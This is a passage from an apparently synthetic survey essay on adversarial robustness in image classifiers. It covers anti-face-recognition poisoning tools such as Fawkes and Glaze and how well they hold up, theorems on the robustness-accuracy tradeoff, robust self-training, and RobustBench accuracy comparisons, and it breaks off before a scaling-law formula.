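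Their main example is a peaceful protest. Photographers could alter their pictures before posting them so that software can't identify the protesters, who could also wear masks or patterned clothing. A government with a more robust model could identify them anyway. Albert and colleagues imagine each side countering the other until the government stops using faces and recognizes people by their irises or the way they walk. They take this as a warning that securing models can lead to more invasive surveillance. But the government in their example changes methods because its face recognition is still too easy to fool, and robust face recognition would have removed that reason.

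They also argue that defences can obstruct outside audits. Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A person could use it to find out whether a company had trained a face-recognition model on their picture, and perhaps sue. Researchers could use other attacks to reconstruct a credit-scoring model and check whether it relies on race or gender. Neither attack needs to make the model err, so a model could resist every adversarial example and still be open to both. This argument therefore concerns security more broadly than adversarial robustness.

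### Protective optimization technologies

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) calls tools that let people resist an algorithm from outside, without its provider's cooperation, "protective optimization technologies". They may correct a harm, shift it elsewhere or expose it. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) points out that the provider may have neither the incentive nor the means to fix the problem. Some examples need little technology. Uber drivers have switched off the app together to raise fares, and customers of the grocery service Instacart have tipped 22 cents in the app and paid the rest of the tip in cash at the door.

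Kulynych and colleagues write the design of such a tool as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{x'}\ \{\,C(x \to x'),\ -B(\theta^*)\,\} \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, U(x', \theta)$$

Here x is the data the provider would normally receive, x′ is the data after people have changed it, and C is the cost of the change. The provider chooses the settings θ that maximize its gain U. B measures how much those settings benefit the people affected, who want a large benefit at a low cost. These people plan around the provider's best response, which reverses the roles in adversarial training, where the model's owner plans around the attacker's best response.

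Kulynych and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using 1,000 German loan records. They wanted to reduce wrongful refusals of applicants with little money in their accounts. Volunteers would take out and repay carefully chosen loans, which would change the bank's model when the bank retrained it. Ten such loans reduced wrongful refusals by nine, or by seven when the simulation included other people's new loans. But the bank also approved more people who couldn't repay, especially after the seventh loan. The method assumes that the volunteers have the bank's training data. Kulynych and colleagues also doubt that more lending would always help, since poorer people pay more for credit and may end up worse off.

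Kulynych and colleagues' other case is Leonia, a town in New Jersey where the navigation app Waze sent drivers through residential streets. The town briefly closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues calculated which streets the town could slow down instead, for example with speed bumps. In their model, Waze began to send drivers through the town when highway traffic slowed to about 31 mph. If the town could increase the driving time on each street by up to 75%, this wouldn't happen until highway traffic slowed to 19 mph. Residents' own journeys would also take longer, and the traffic would probably move to another town. Making Waze more robust wouldn't stop this method from working, because the streets really would be slower and Waze's routes would be correct.

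### Good of its kind

If robustness is good in a system that detects tumours and bad in one used to hunt dissidents, its value depends on the system's use. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks as neutral tools whose effects depend on context and intent, and the same could be true of defences. Albert and colleagues go further, saying that machine learning especially suits institutions that want to control large populations. If they are right, a general improvement in robustness would help these institutions more than the people they watch. They support their claim about who uses the technology with examples, not measurements.

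Robustness could still make a system better at what it is for. Sharpness makes a knife better, even in a murderer's hands, because knives are for cutting. In the same way, a face-recognition system that no disguise can fool is better at recognizing faces. But this is no reason to sharpen the murderer's knife or to improve a system that shouldn't be in use.

The example of the dissidents doesn't quite refute the view that robustness has final value. We can think that knowledge is good for its own sake and still object to a burglar learning the combination of a safe, because the harm outweighs the good. A defender of robustness could likewise say that robustness in a surveillance system is good in itself but outweighed by the harm. But then the robust system should be better in some way once we set the harm aside, and that way is as hard to identify here as it was for the classifier that always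 answers "cat".

Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors refuse customers with poor human-rights records and not help them defend their systems against protesters. They admit that voluntary rules of this kind have had limited success in stopping abuses of commercial spyware. The view is also less useful to researchers who publish general methods, because no technique for improving robustness works only in beneficial applications, a point made in one conference statement in the later survey by Albert and colleagues.

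### Fraudsters and protesters

A face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, as Albert and colleagues acknowledge. Kulynych and colleagues' examples raise the same difficulty. In one, someone alters a video so that a copyright filter doesn't remove a clip they have a legal right to use, but people who illegally stream boxing matches want to fool the same filters. In another, doctors change the codes on insurance claims to get higher payments when treatment is expensive, which is close to the upcoding that Finlayson and colleagues described.

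Kulynych and colleagues expect providers to complain that people are gaming the system, and reply that their own concern is social justice and the people least able to cope with an algorithm's effects. That may justify what those people do, but it doesn't stop anyone else from using the same weakness. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that if several groups use such tools against each other, those with the most knowledge and resources will probably win.

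Whether a system deserves protection depends on how it is used as well as what type of system it is. The same face-recognition model might unlock a phone, where the likely attacker is a thief, or search a crowd for dissidents. If both honest people and criminals attack a system, we have to compare what each group gains and what the rest of us lose. Fragility doesn't help people who never attack the system, including those the police stop because of its ordinary mistakes, which may be more common for some groups than others.

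### Tests of tools that protect photographs

The argument for leaving a harmful system fragile is stronger if the people it is used on can exploit the weakness. Fawkes, a free program released in 2020, makes small changes to people's photographs before they post them online. If a company then trains a face-recognition system on these photographs, the system should fail to recognize those people in ordinary pictures, such as those from a security camera. Altering the data a model learns from in this way is called data poisoning.

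Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. Against an ordinary model, the tools raised the error rate for a protected person from 8% to between 55% and 77%. When the researchers trained the model on examples altered with the same tools, which anyone can use, the error rate for protected people fell to that of the average user.

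A company could also wait for a newer facial recognition model that defeats the protection. The first version of Fawkes came out in July 2020 and didn't work against MagFace, a model published the following March. An update in April 2021 completely fooled the model it targeted but also failed against MagFace. People who had used the old version couldn't regain their privacy by switching to the new one. When half of a person's pictures had the old protection and half had the new, even the model the update targeted made errors only 6% of the time.

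Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think any such tool will have this problem. A person has to choose the protection before posting a picture, and that protection has to fool every future model. The company, meanwhile, can keep the picture and choose its method later. Even a perfect tool would come too late for people who already have unprotected pictures online.

Someone who wears a disguise against face recognition does so after the system is built, and can adapt to it. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports tests of three patterns worn on the face, with 20 people and 1,120 photographs, and claims that such patterns can hinder recognition. But anyone who keeps photographs of the wearer can search them again with a better model.

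Newer tests of altered photographs gave different results. In *FDeID-Toolbox*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) rebuilt 17 methods of hiding a person's identity and compared them under the same conditions. On a standard set of face photographs, the five methods that make subtle changes protected between 0.4% and 23% of pictures, depending on the method and the recognition model. Two methods that replace the face with someone else's protected more than 90%, but they are no use to someone who wants to share a picture of themselves.

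Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, report much better results for their tool, FaceCloak. Averaged over six recognition models, it stopped the system from naming the right person 85% to 88% of the time, depending on which model they had used to design the changes. The figure fell to 79% to 83% when the system could suggest five people, which matters because police can look through a list of suggestions. The two groups used different tasks and data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. FaceCloak's pictures will also have to work against future models.

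### Tests of tools that protect artists

An image generator can learn to imitate an artist from a few pictures. *Glaze* (2023) presents a tool that slightly alters an artist's work so that a generator trained on it learns a different style. In the developers' survey, 92% of artists found the changes small. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tests Glaze and two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. Participants compared pairs of imitations, one made from protected art and one from unprotected art. They should prefer the imitation of protected art about half the time if a tool has no effect, and almost never if it works very well.

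The most effective way round the protection used only ordinary image software, and with it the median across artists was above 40% for all three tools. The figure for Glaze was 30% even when nobody tried to get round it, although its developers' results implied at most 10%. The judges were online workers, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses, but buyers of art may not be experts either. Glaze's developers released a new version to resist these methods, but it doesn't protect pictures that other people have already downloaded.

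Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that ordinary image generators could defeat six kinds of protection, including some watermarks. More capable generators did this better, so the problem will probably get worse. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) proposes choosing the method and strength of protection separately for each picture, because protection that is good on average can still be too weak for some pictures. It leaves open which methods can resist determined attempts to remove the protection.

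An unreliable tool can be worse than none if it leads people to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. These failures also weaken the practical case for holding back research on robustness. MagFace defeated Fawkes without being trained against it, so ordinary progress in face recognition may remove this kind of protection anyway.

### Law as an alternative

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people should push for laws against invasive face recognition. A law can cover pictures that companies have already collected, and it can protect people who have never heard of Fawkes. It keeps working when a better model appears. It can also allow a bank to identify a robber while forbidding the police to identify peaceful protesters, which no technical weakness can do. Several American cities had banned their police from using face recognition by 2020. Wei and colleagues note that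 the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for processing biometric data.

This is little help when the government is doing the harm. *AuraMask* (2026), which describes photo filters designed to hinder face recognition, cites police forces that have used face recognition to identify and arrest political opponents. It also cites employers who have used it to undermine unions. People in these situations may have no court or regulator to turn to, and a technical weakness in the system may be their only protection.

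Dissidents take the greatest risk in relying on tools that disguise their photographs from facial recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a detector that found 99.8% of the pictures altered with two such tools, Fawkes and LowKey, with very few false alarms, and they warn that the police might target people whose pictures show signs of tampering. A dissident might still reasonably prefer an imperfect disguise to none. But people who protect their photographs usually have no access to the system they are trying to fool, so they can't check whether the protection has worked.

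## Whether robustness and accuracy conflict in principle

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, as it did with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Better methods may remove this loss of accuracy if current methods cause it, but if it comes from the data, anyone who wants robustness will always have to accept more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each explanation. These theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data, so much of the disagreement is about which assumptions fit real tasks.

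### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues invented a classification problem in which no method can avoid the cost. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

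The second expression means that each weak feature varies independently around ηy, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. A single weak feature then has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its expected value is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The average therefore has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training will give it more weight than the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

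Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by this amount towards the wrong label moves its expected value from ηy to −ηy, and the average of the weak features then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is safe because changing its sign would take a shift of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack.

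A cleverer classifier might be expected to combine the advantages of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can do so fully. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof relies on the attack making the weak features look exactly as they would under the other label. An attacked input labelled +1 whose strong feature is correct therefore looks the same as an unattacked input labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both inputs the same label, so it gets exactly one of them right.

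The strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, which would account for its entire 1% error rate. It can then be right about at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is correct. Those make up 95% of all attacked inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. Getting some of the other 5% right wouldn't raise this limit, because it would require too many additional errors on ordinary inputs.

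The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 76% at 96% clean accuracy, and 95% at 95% clean accuracy. The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the second limit. More training data wouldn't change these limits, because they apply even to someone who knows the exact probabilities.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real task, telling handwritten fives from sevens with a linear classifier. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. The researchers then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. When they kept few enough pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised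 clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

### Natural error and boundary error

A second example comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by splitting a model's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Together they cover every failure under attack, since an attacker can leave an input alone if the model already gets it wrong.

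In their example, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into stripes whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. Each stripe has width ε, the attacker's budget, so a budget of 0.1 gives ten stripes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but the attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe and change the answer, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so by the usual measure it is more robust than the first, even though it is useless.

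The split doesn't show that accuracy and robustness must conflict, because on other data both errors could be zero. Its practical use is in training. Zhang and colleagues' method, called TRADES, minimizes a loss with one part for each kind of error:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big) \Big]$$

The training objective used by Zhang and colleagues has two parts. The first rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalizes the difference between the model's output on x and its output on x′, the altered input that an attacker chooses to make this difference as large as possible. Standard adversarial training instead compares the output on the attacked input with the correct label. Separating the two parts lets the designer choose how much weight, 1/λ, to give the second. When Zhang and colleagues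 raised this weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. They think this is because digits are easier to classify, which would mean that the drop in clean accuracy depends heavily on the task.

### Classes that lie far apart

In both examples, an attacker can move an input into a region that belongs to the other class. That may not be possible with real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if inputs from different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within a budget of ε.

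Their proof describes such a classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose nearest possible member is closest. Suppose an attacker moves a picture of a cat by at most ε. The altered picture is within ε of the original, which is a genuine cat picture. Every dog picture is more than 2ε from the original, and therefore more than ε from the altered picture. The classifier therefore still labels it a cat.

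The distances in this classifier also can't change faster than the input moves, a property the simplest certificates rely on. Mangal and colleagues build on this result to argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification don't conflict in theory when classes are well separated.

To find out whether real classes are this far apart, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from every picture in four datasets to the nearest training picture with a different label, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The table compares the smallest distances they found with twice the typical perturbation budget.

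| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Nine-class ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass, though Yang and colleagues first had to remove three of the 73,257 house-number examples, including a duplicated picture with conflicting labels. The nine-class ImageNet also had a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. On the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the gap between classes is wide enough for an attacker to shift every pixel by about 27 steps of brightness, compared with the usual 8. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict "is not inherent" and comes from current training methods.

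The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. In ℓ∞ distance, two pictures count as far apart if a single pixel differs a lot. The theorem also requires a gap between all possible members of different classes, but the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation, and say that the existence of a robust classifier for new pictures follows only if the samples are representative.

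Inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' example would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs with different labels will practically always differ by more than 1 in at least one feature, while twice the attacker's budget is only 0.12. Any sample of realistic size would therefore look well separated. A classifier could be accurate and robust on that sample by memorizing it, but the theorem's limit would still apply on new inputs. So a gap between differently labeled pictures in a dataset doesn't show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new pictures.

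A better reason to think a classifier can be both robust and accurate is that people can label photographs and don't notice the attacker's changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments show that useful patterns of this kind exist. If both points are right, human vision shows that a robust model could be about as accurate as a person, but accuracy beyond that could still conflict with robustness.

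### Robustness at every possible input

Even where classes are well separated, a classifier cannot be robust at every input. If a picture of a cat is gradually blended into a picture of a dog, a classifier that labels both correctly must switch its answer somewhere in between, and at that point an arbitrarily small change reverses the answer. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses this argument to prove that no classifier with real-valued inputs is robust at every input unless it always gives the same answer. The result also holds for digital pictures, which have discrete levels of brightness, once the attacker can change a pixel by a full level.

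A certificate of robustness for one photograph remains true even though the classifier is fragile on other inputs, so Izza and Marques-Silva go too far when they infer that attempts to certify robustness are futile. They criticize a definition under which a certified classifier gives a guarantee for any input, and such a classifier is impossible. The fragile points of Yang and colleagues' classifier all lie in the gaps between classes, where there are no real pictures. A blend halfway between a cat and a dog may have no correct label, so an unstable answer there does little harm.

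The two researchers object to the reply that only realistic inputs matter, because we have to infer what is realistic from a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and an unlikely input can still occur. The objection is fair where attackers can submit any input. But although it limits what a certificate covers, it doesn't show that robustness around ordinary inputs must reduce accuracy on them.

### Learning the robust classifier

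Izza and Marques-Silva also use a small example to show that training can miss a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. It learned a threshold of about 0.695, which classifies all five correctly, but lowering 0.7 by 0.006 changes the predicted class. A threshold of 0.55 would have been just as accurate and would have withstood any change smaller than 0.15.

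The better boundary is easy to see with one feature, but finding it may take far more examples when there are thousands. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes that a straight boundary can separate, where the gap between them is only just wide enough for the attacker's budget. Many boundaries separate the classes, so learning an accurate one can be fairly easy, but only one is perfectly robust. To find it, the learner needs examples from the edges of both classes, and the number required grows with the number of features.

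Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In a simple model of the data, the examples needed for robust learning exceeded those needed for ordinary learning by a factor that grew with the number of features. A linear classifier helps to explain why. It gives each feature i a weight wᵢ and adds up the weighted features, answering +1 if the total is positive. If the correct answer is +1, the worst attack reduces the total to

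$$\sum_i w_i x_i \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

When a classifier is trained on few examples, its estimated weights contain random errors. On an ordinary input, some of these errors raise the total and others lower it, so they mostly cancel out. An attacker prevents this by pushing each feature in whichever direction does harm. The attacker can exploit even a feature that should have no weight if its estimated weight isn't exactly zero. A classifier with thousands of features can therefore become accurate with far fewer examples than it needs to become robust.

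Tsipras and colleagues point out that unlimited data would remove the problem Schmidt and colleagues describe, but not the one in their own example. Yang and colleagues' classifier also needs unlimited data, because it measures distances to every possible picture of a cat, and a real learner has only the pictures in its training set.

Robustness requires more data, but that alone doesn't explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation by studying linear problems in which the true rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They proved that adding correctly labelled, altered examples to the training set can still make the learned rule worse on ordinary inputs.

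A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose the true answer is always x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and x₂ is zero in every ordinary input. The learner sees one example, (1, 0, 1), with the answer 2. Many rules fit this example, and we assume the learner picks the one with the smallest weights (measured by the sum of their squares), which is x₁ + x₃. This rule is right for all ordinary inputs. But if an attacker adds 1 to x₁ and subtracts 1 from x₂, the rule's output rises by 1 while the true answer stays the same.

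Robust training adds the altered example (2, −1, 1), correctly labelled 2. The smallest weights that fit both examples are ⅔, ⅔ and 4/3. The new rule withstands the attack but gets ordinary inputs wrong.

| Input | True answer | Ordinary training | With the altered example | With unlabelled inputs too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), ordinary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, −1, 1), attacked | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
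| (1, 0, 0), ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |

The last column shows a remedy called robust self-training. The learner trains in the ordinary way, then uses the resulting rule to label extra unlabeled inputs, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It then trains robustly on all the data. The extra inputs keep the robust rule from changing answers that the ordinary rule got right, and only the true rule fits. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for linear problems of this kind, robust self-training improves robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy. They also found that on CIFAR-10 it improved both robustness and ordinary accuracy, compared with robust training without the extra data.

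Zhang and colleagues note that TRADES can also use unlabelled pictures, because the part of its loss that rewards stability compares two of the model's outputs and doesn't use the correct label. Unlabelled photographs are easy to collect, so this is a practical way to reduce the loss of accuracy. However, the first model must be accurate, because the robust model will also learn its mistakes. No amount of unlabelled data would help in Tsipras and colleagues' example, where the accurate rule and the robust rule differ.

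Experiments by Yang and colleagues fit the view that learning is a large part of the problem. Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training all did much better on their training pictures than on new ones, both with and without attacks. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing examples, narrowed this gap for TRADES and robust self-training and improved both clean and robust accuracy on new pictures. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, but we would also expect a large gap if robust learning needs more examples than these datasets contain. We therefore can't tell from their results what better methods could achieve with the same data.

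### Changing the definition of robustness

Part of the conflict may come from how researchers define robustness. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, argues that papers often confuse different definitions, and that this can produce claims that only appear to contradict each other. She distinguishes three, which differ in what they compare the model's answer on an altered input with. Applied to the worst changes in Zhang and colleagues' striped example, they give very different scores:

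| The answer on the altered input should match | Classifier that knows the stripes | Classifier that always answers "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The true label of the original input | 0% | 50% |
| The model's own answer on the original input | 0% | 100% |
| The true label of the altered input | 100% | 0% |

Robust accuracy normally uses the first definition, and local robustness uses the second. Both penalize the classifier that has learned the stripes for changing its output when the correct answer changes. The third definition doesn't, so under it the striped example contains no conflict. Liu notes that researchers rarely use this definition because they usually don't know the true label of an altered input.

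Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) made a proposal along these lines in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. They argue that the usual robust error demands too much smoothness, since it wants the model's output to stay constant throughout the region around each input. Let P(x) stand for the true probabilities of the labels given an input x, and let D measure how far the model's probabilities f differ from them. The proposal replaces the first expression below with the second:

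$$\max_{x'} D\big(P(x),\, f(x')\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \max_{x'} D\big(P(x'),\, f(x')\big)$$

Under this definition, a model that gives the true probabilities for every input has no robust error, so perfect accuracy and perfect robustness can't conflict. This seems right for an ambiguous picture. If a change makes a blurry 4 look more like a 9, a good model should assign a lower probability to 4.

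The new definition works less well when an attacker is trying to deceive the model. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, an attacked input labelled +1 looks just like an ordinary input labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Given only those features, −1 is far more probable, so it is the right answer under the new definition. But the attacker hasn't changed what the object is. If +1 means that a file is malware, the file still does its damage, and a model that labels it safe counts as robust. The definition removes the conflict here by no longer counting the successful attack as a failure. For security, the original input's label is the one that matters, as long as the attacker's change leaves the object the same.

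### Causal models

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, propose a single explanation for several conflicts. They describe robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability as requirements that a model's behaviour stay the same under certain changes. Privacy, for instance, requires that adding or removing one person's data make little difference. Training for accuracy conflicts with these requirements because it encourages a model to use any pattern in the training data that predicts the label, including patterns the requirements rule out.

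Binkyte and colleagues propose modeling cause and effect. For the classifier that associates tennis balls with dogs, a causal model would identify the ball as a pattern that may fail when circumstances change. Training could then stop the classifier from relying on it while keeping more stable patterns. The researchers recommend judging models by their accuracy under such changes instead of on the original data. They support the proposal with published cases and a simulation on artificial data, in which causal knowledge improved all four properties without reducing accuracy.

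They use "robustness" to mean steady performance when the source of the data changes, such as a move to a different hospital. Their argument doesn't carry over easily to an attacker who can make any small change. They favour features that cause the label, arguing that these stay predictive when other things change. But in Tsipras and colleagues' example, the label generates all the features, so none of them causes it. A causal model could still represent the attack as changing the weak features but not the sign of the strong one. That would then justify relying on the strong feature, and clean accuracy would still fall from 99.9% to 95%.

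The 95% classifier is better when measured by accuracy under attack, but it still makes more mistakes when nobody attacks. Choosing the measure therefore involves judging how often attacks will happen and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A designer also needs experiments or prior knowledge of the task to build a causal model. Binkyte and colleagues accept that observational data alone generally can't show which patterns are stable.

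## How much accuracy robust image classifiers lose

The theorems don't establish how much accuracy a robust classifier must lose on real photographs. Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would have been after ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up that figure for 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024. The models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack.

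### Choosing a fair comparison

The loss depends on which ordinary model we compare against. On average, the 30 robust ImageNet models were 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which scored 91.0%. But some of that difference comes from the networks' design and size rather than robust training. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the average loss on ImageNet was 8.5 points.

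Only 90 of the robust models had an ordinary counterpart with the same architecture and a published score. For another 94, Bunzel used an ordinary model with a related architecture, which makes the comparison less reliable. For example, the ordinary model compared with the top CIFAR-100 model is listed at 95.34% accuracy, which seems to be its score on CIFAR-10. The last two columns of this table therefore cover only the exact matches.

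| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy (mean) | Robust accuracy (mean) | Ordinary counterpart (median) | Loss of clean accuracy (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 96.00% | 7.92 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 95.11% | 4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 78.18% | 13.96 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 83.12% | 8.52 points (30 models) |

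The clean and robust accuracies are averages over all the robust models in each row, so the loss isn't exactly the difference between the columns. Individual models also vary a lot. On ImageNet, the results ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

Robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture may have been trained differently. Many robust models learned from millions of extra images, which can hide some of the accuracy lost to robustness. *Double Visual Defense* reports one case in which CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.5% to 80.1% after adversarial training. But that training used ImageNet's own labels, which CLIP's original training did not, so the gain doesn't show that robustness improves accuracy. Bunzel used older training recipes for some ordinary networks, which may also make the loss look too small, since newer recipes would probably have made those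 networks more accurate.

Comparing the same networks under ordinary and adversarial training is safer. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this with three sizes of one design on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was between 80.36% and 82.65% with ordinary training and about 10 points lower with adversarial training.

### How the loss depends on the budget

On CIFAR-10, the average loss was about half as large for the ℓ2 budget as for the ℓ∞ budget. The two budgets allow different changes, but the ℓ2 one is smaller in most respects. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can alter each of them by

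$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.009,$$

or about 2.3 steps of brightness, compared with 8 steps under the ℓ∞ budget. The attacker could instead make a much larger change to a few pixels, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

*Double Visual Defense* compares two versions of CLIP that had been through a short period of adversarial training, called FARE, with the same type of budget but different sizes. The original CLIP scored 95.6% on CIFAR-10. The version trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 scored 89.0%, and the version trained with 4/255 scored 76.3%. Doubling the budget roughly tripled the loss in accuracy, but it also raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 12.1% to 27.2%.

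### Progress with one network

Bunzel's averages include many old models, so they overstate how much accuracy a robust model has to lose today. The CIFAR-100 leaderboard on RobustBench lists several robust versions of WideResNet-28-10, a common network that scores 80.75% after ordinary training.

| Year | Generated pictures added to training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss of clean accuracy |
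|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None, but pretrained on other data | 59.23% | 28.42% | 21.5 points |
| 2021 | 1 million | 62.41% | 32.06% | 18.3 points |
| 2023 | 50 million | 72.58% | 38.77% | 8.2 points |
| 2024 | 50 million | 73.85% | 39.18% | 6.9 points |

The network is the same in every row, so a better architecture can't explain the improvement. Robust accuracy rose along with clean accuracy, so the gain in clean accuracy didn't come from accepting less robustness. However, the ordinary network wasn't trained on the generated pictures, which might have improved it too.

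In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether the huge training sets of generated pictures resemble the test pictures so closely that they inflate the scores. If they do, robust models would do worse on pictures from other sources, and some of the progress on CIFAR-100 wouldn't carry over to practical use.

A designer can also recover clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a system of this kind, has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the top-ranked single network. The combination gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, but it has to run two networks for every picture.

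### Scaling laws for adversarial training

The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now smaller still. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Nobody has published this architecture's accuracy with ordinary training, but WideResNet-28-10, a smaller relative, reaches 96.0%. If the larger network would do at least as well, the loss is at least 2.3 points. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network lost almost eight points, and its robust accuracy was only 45.8%.

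Bunzel lists a model with an even higher robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, although the chart captions in *VanillaBench* wrongly give the maximum as 64%. The model uses MeanSparse, a step added to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse seemed to raise a network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the figure to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's. The CIFAR-10 figure may be too high for the same reason.

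Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, then fitted a formula to the results:

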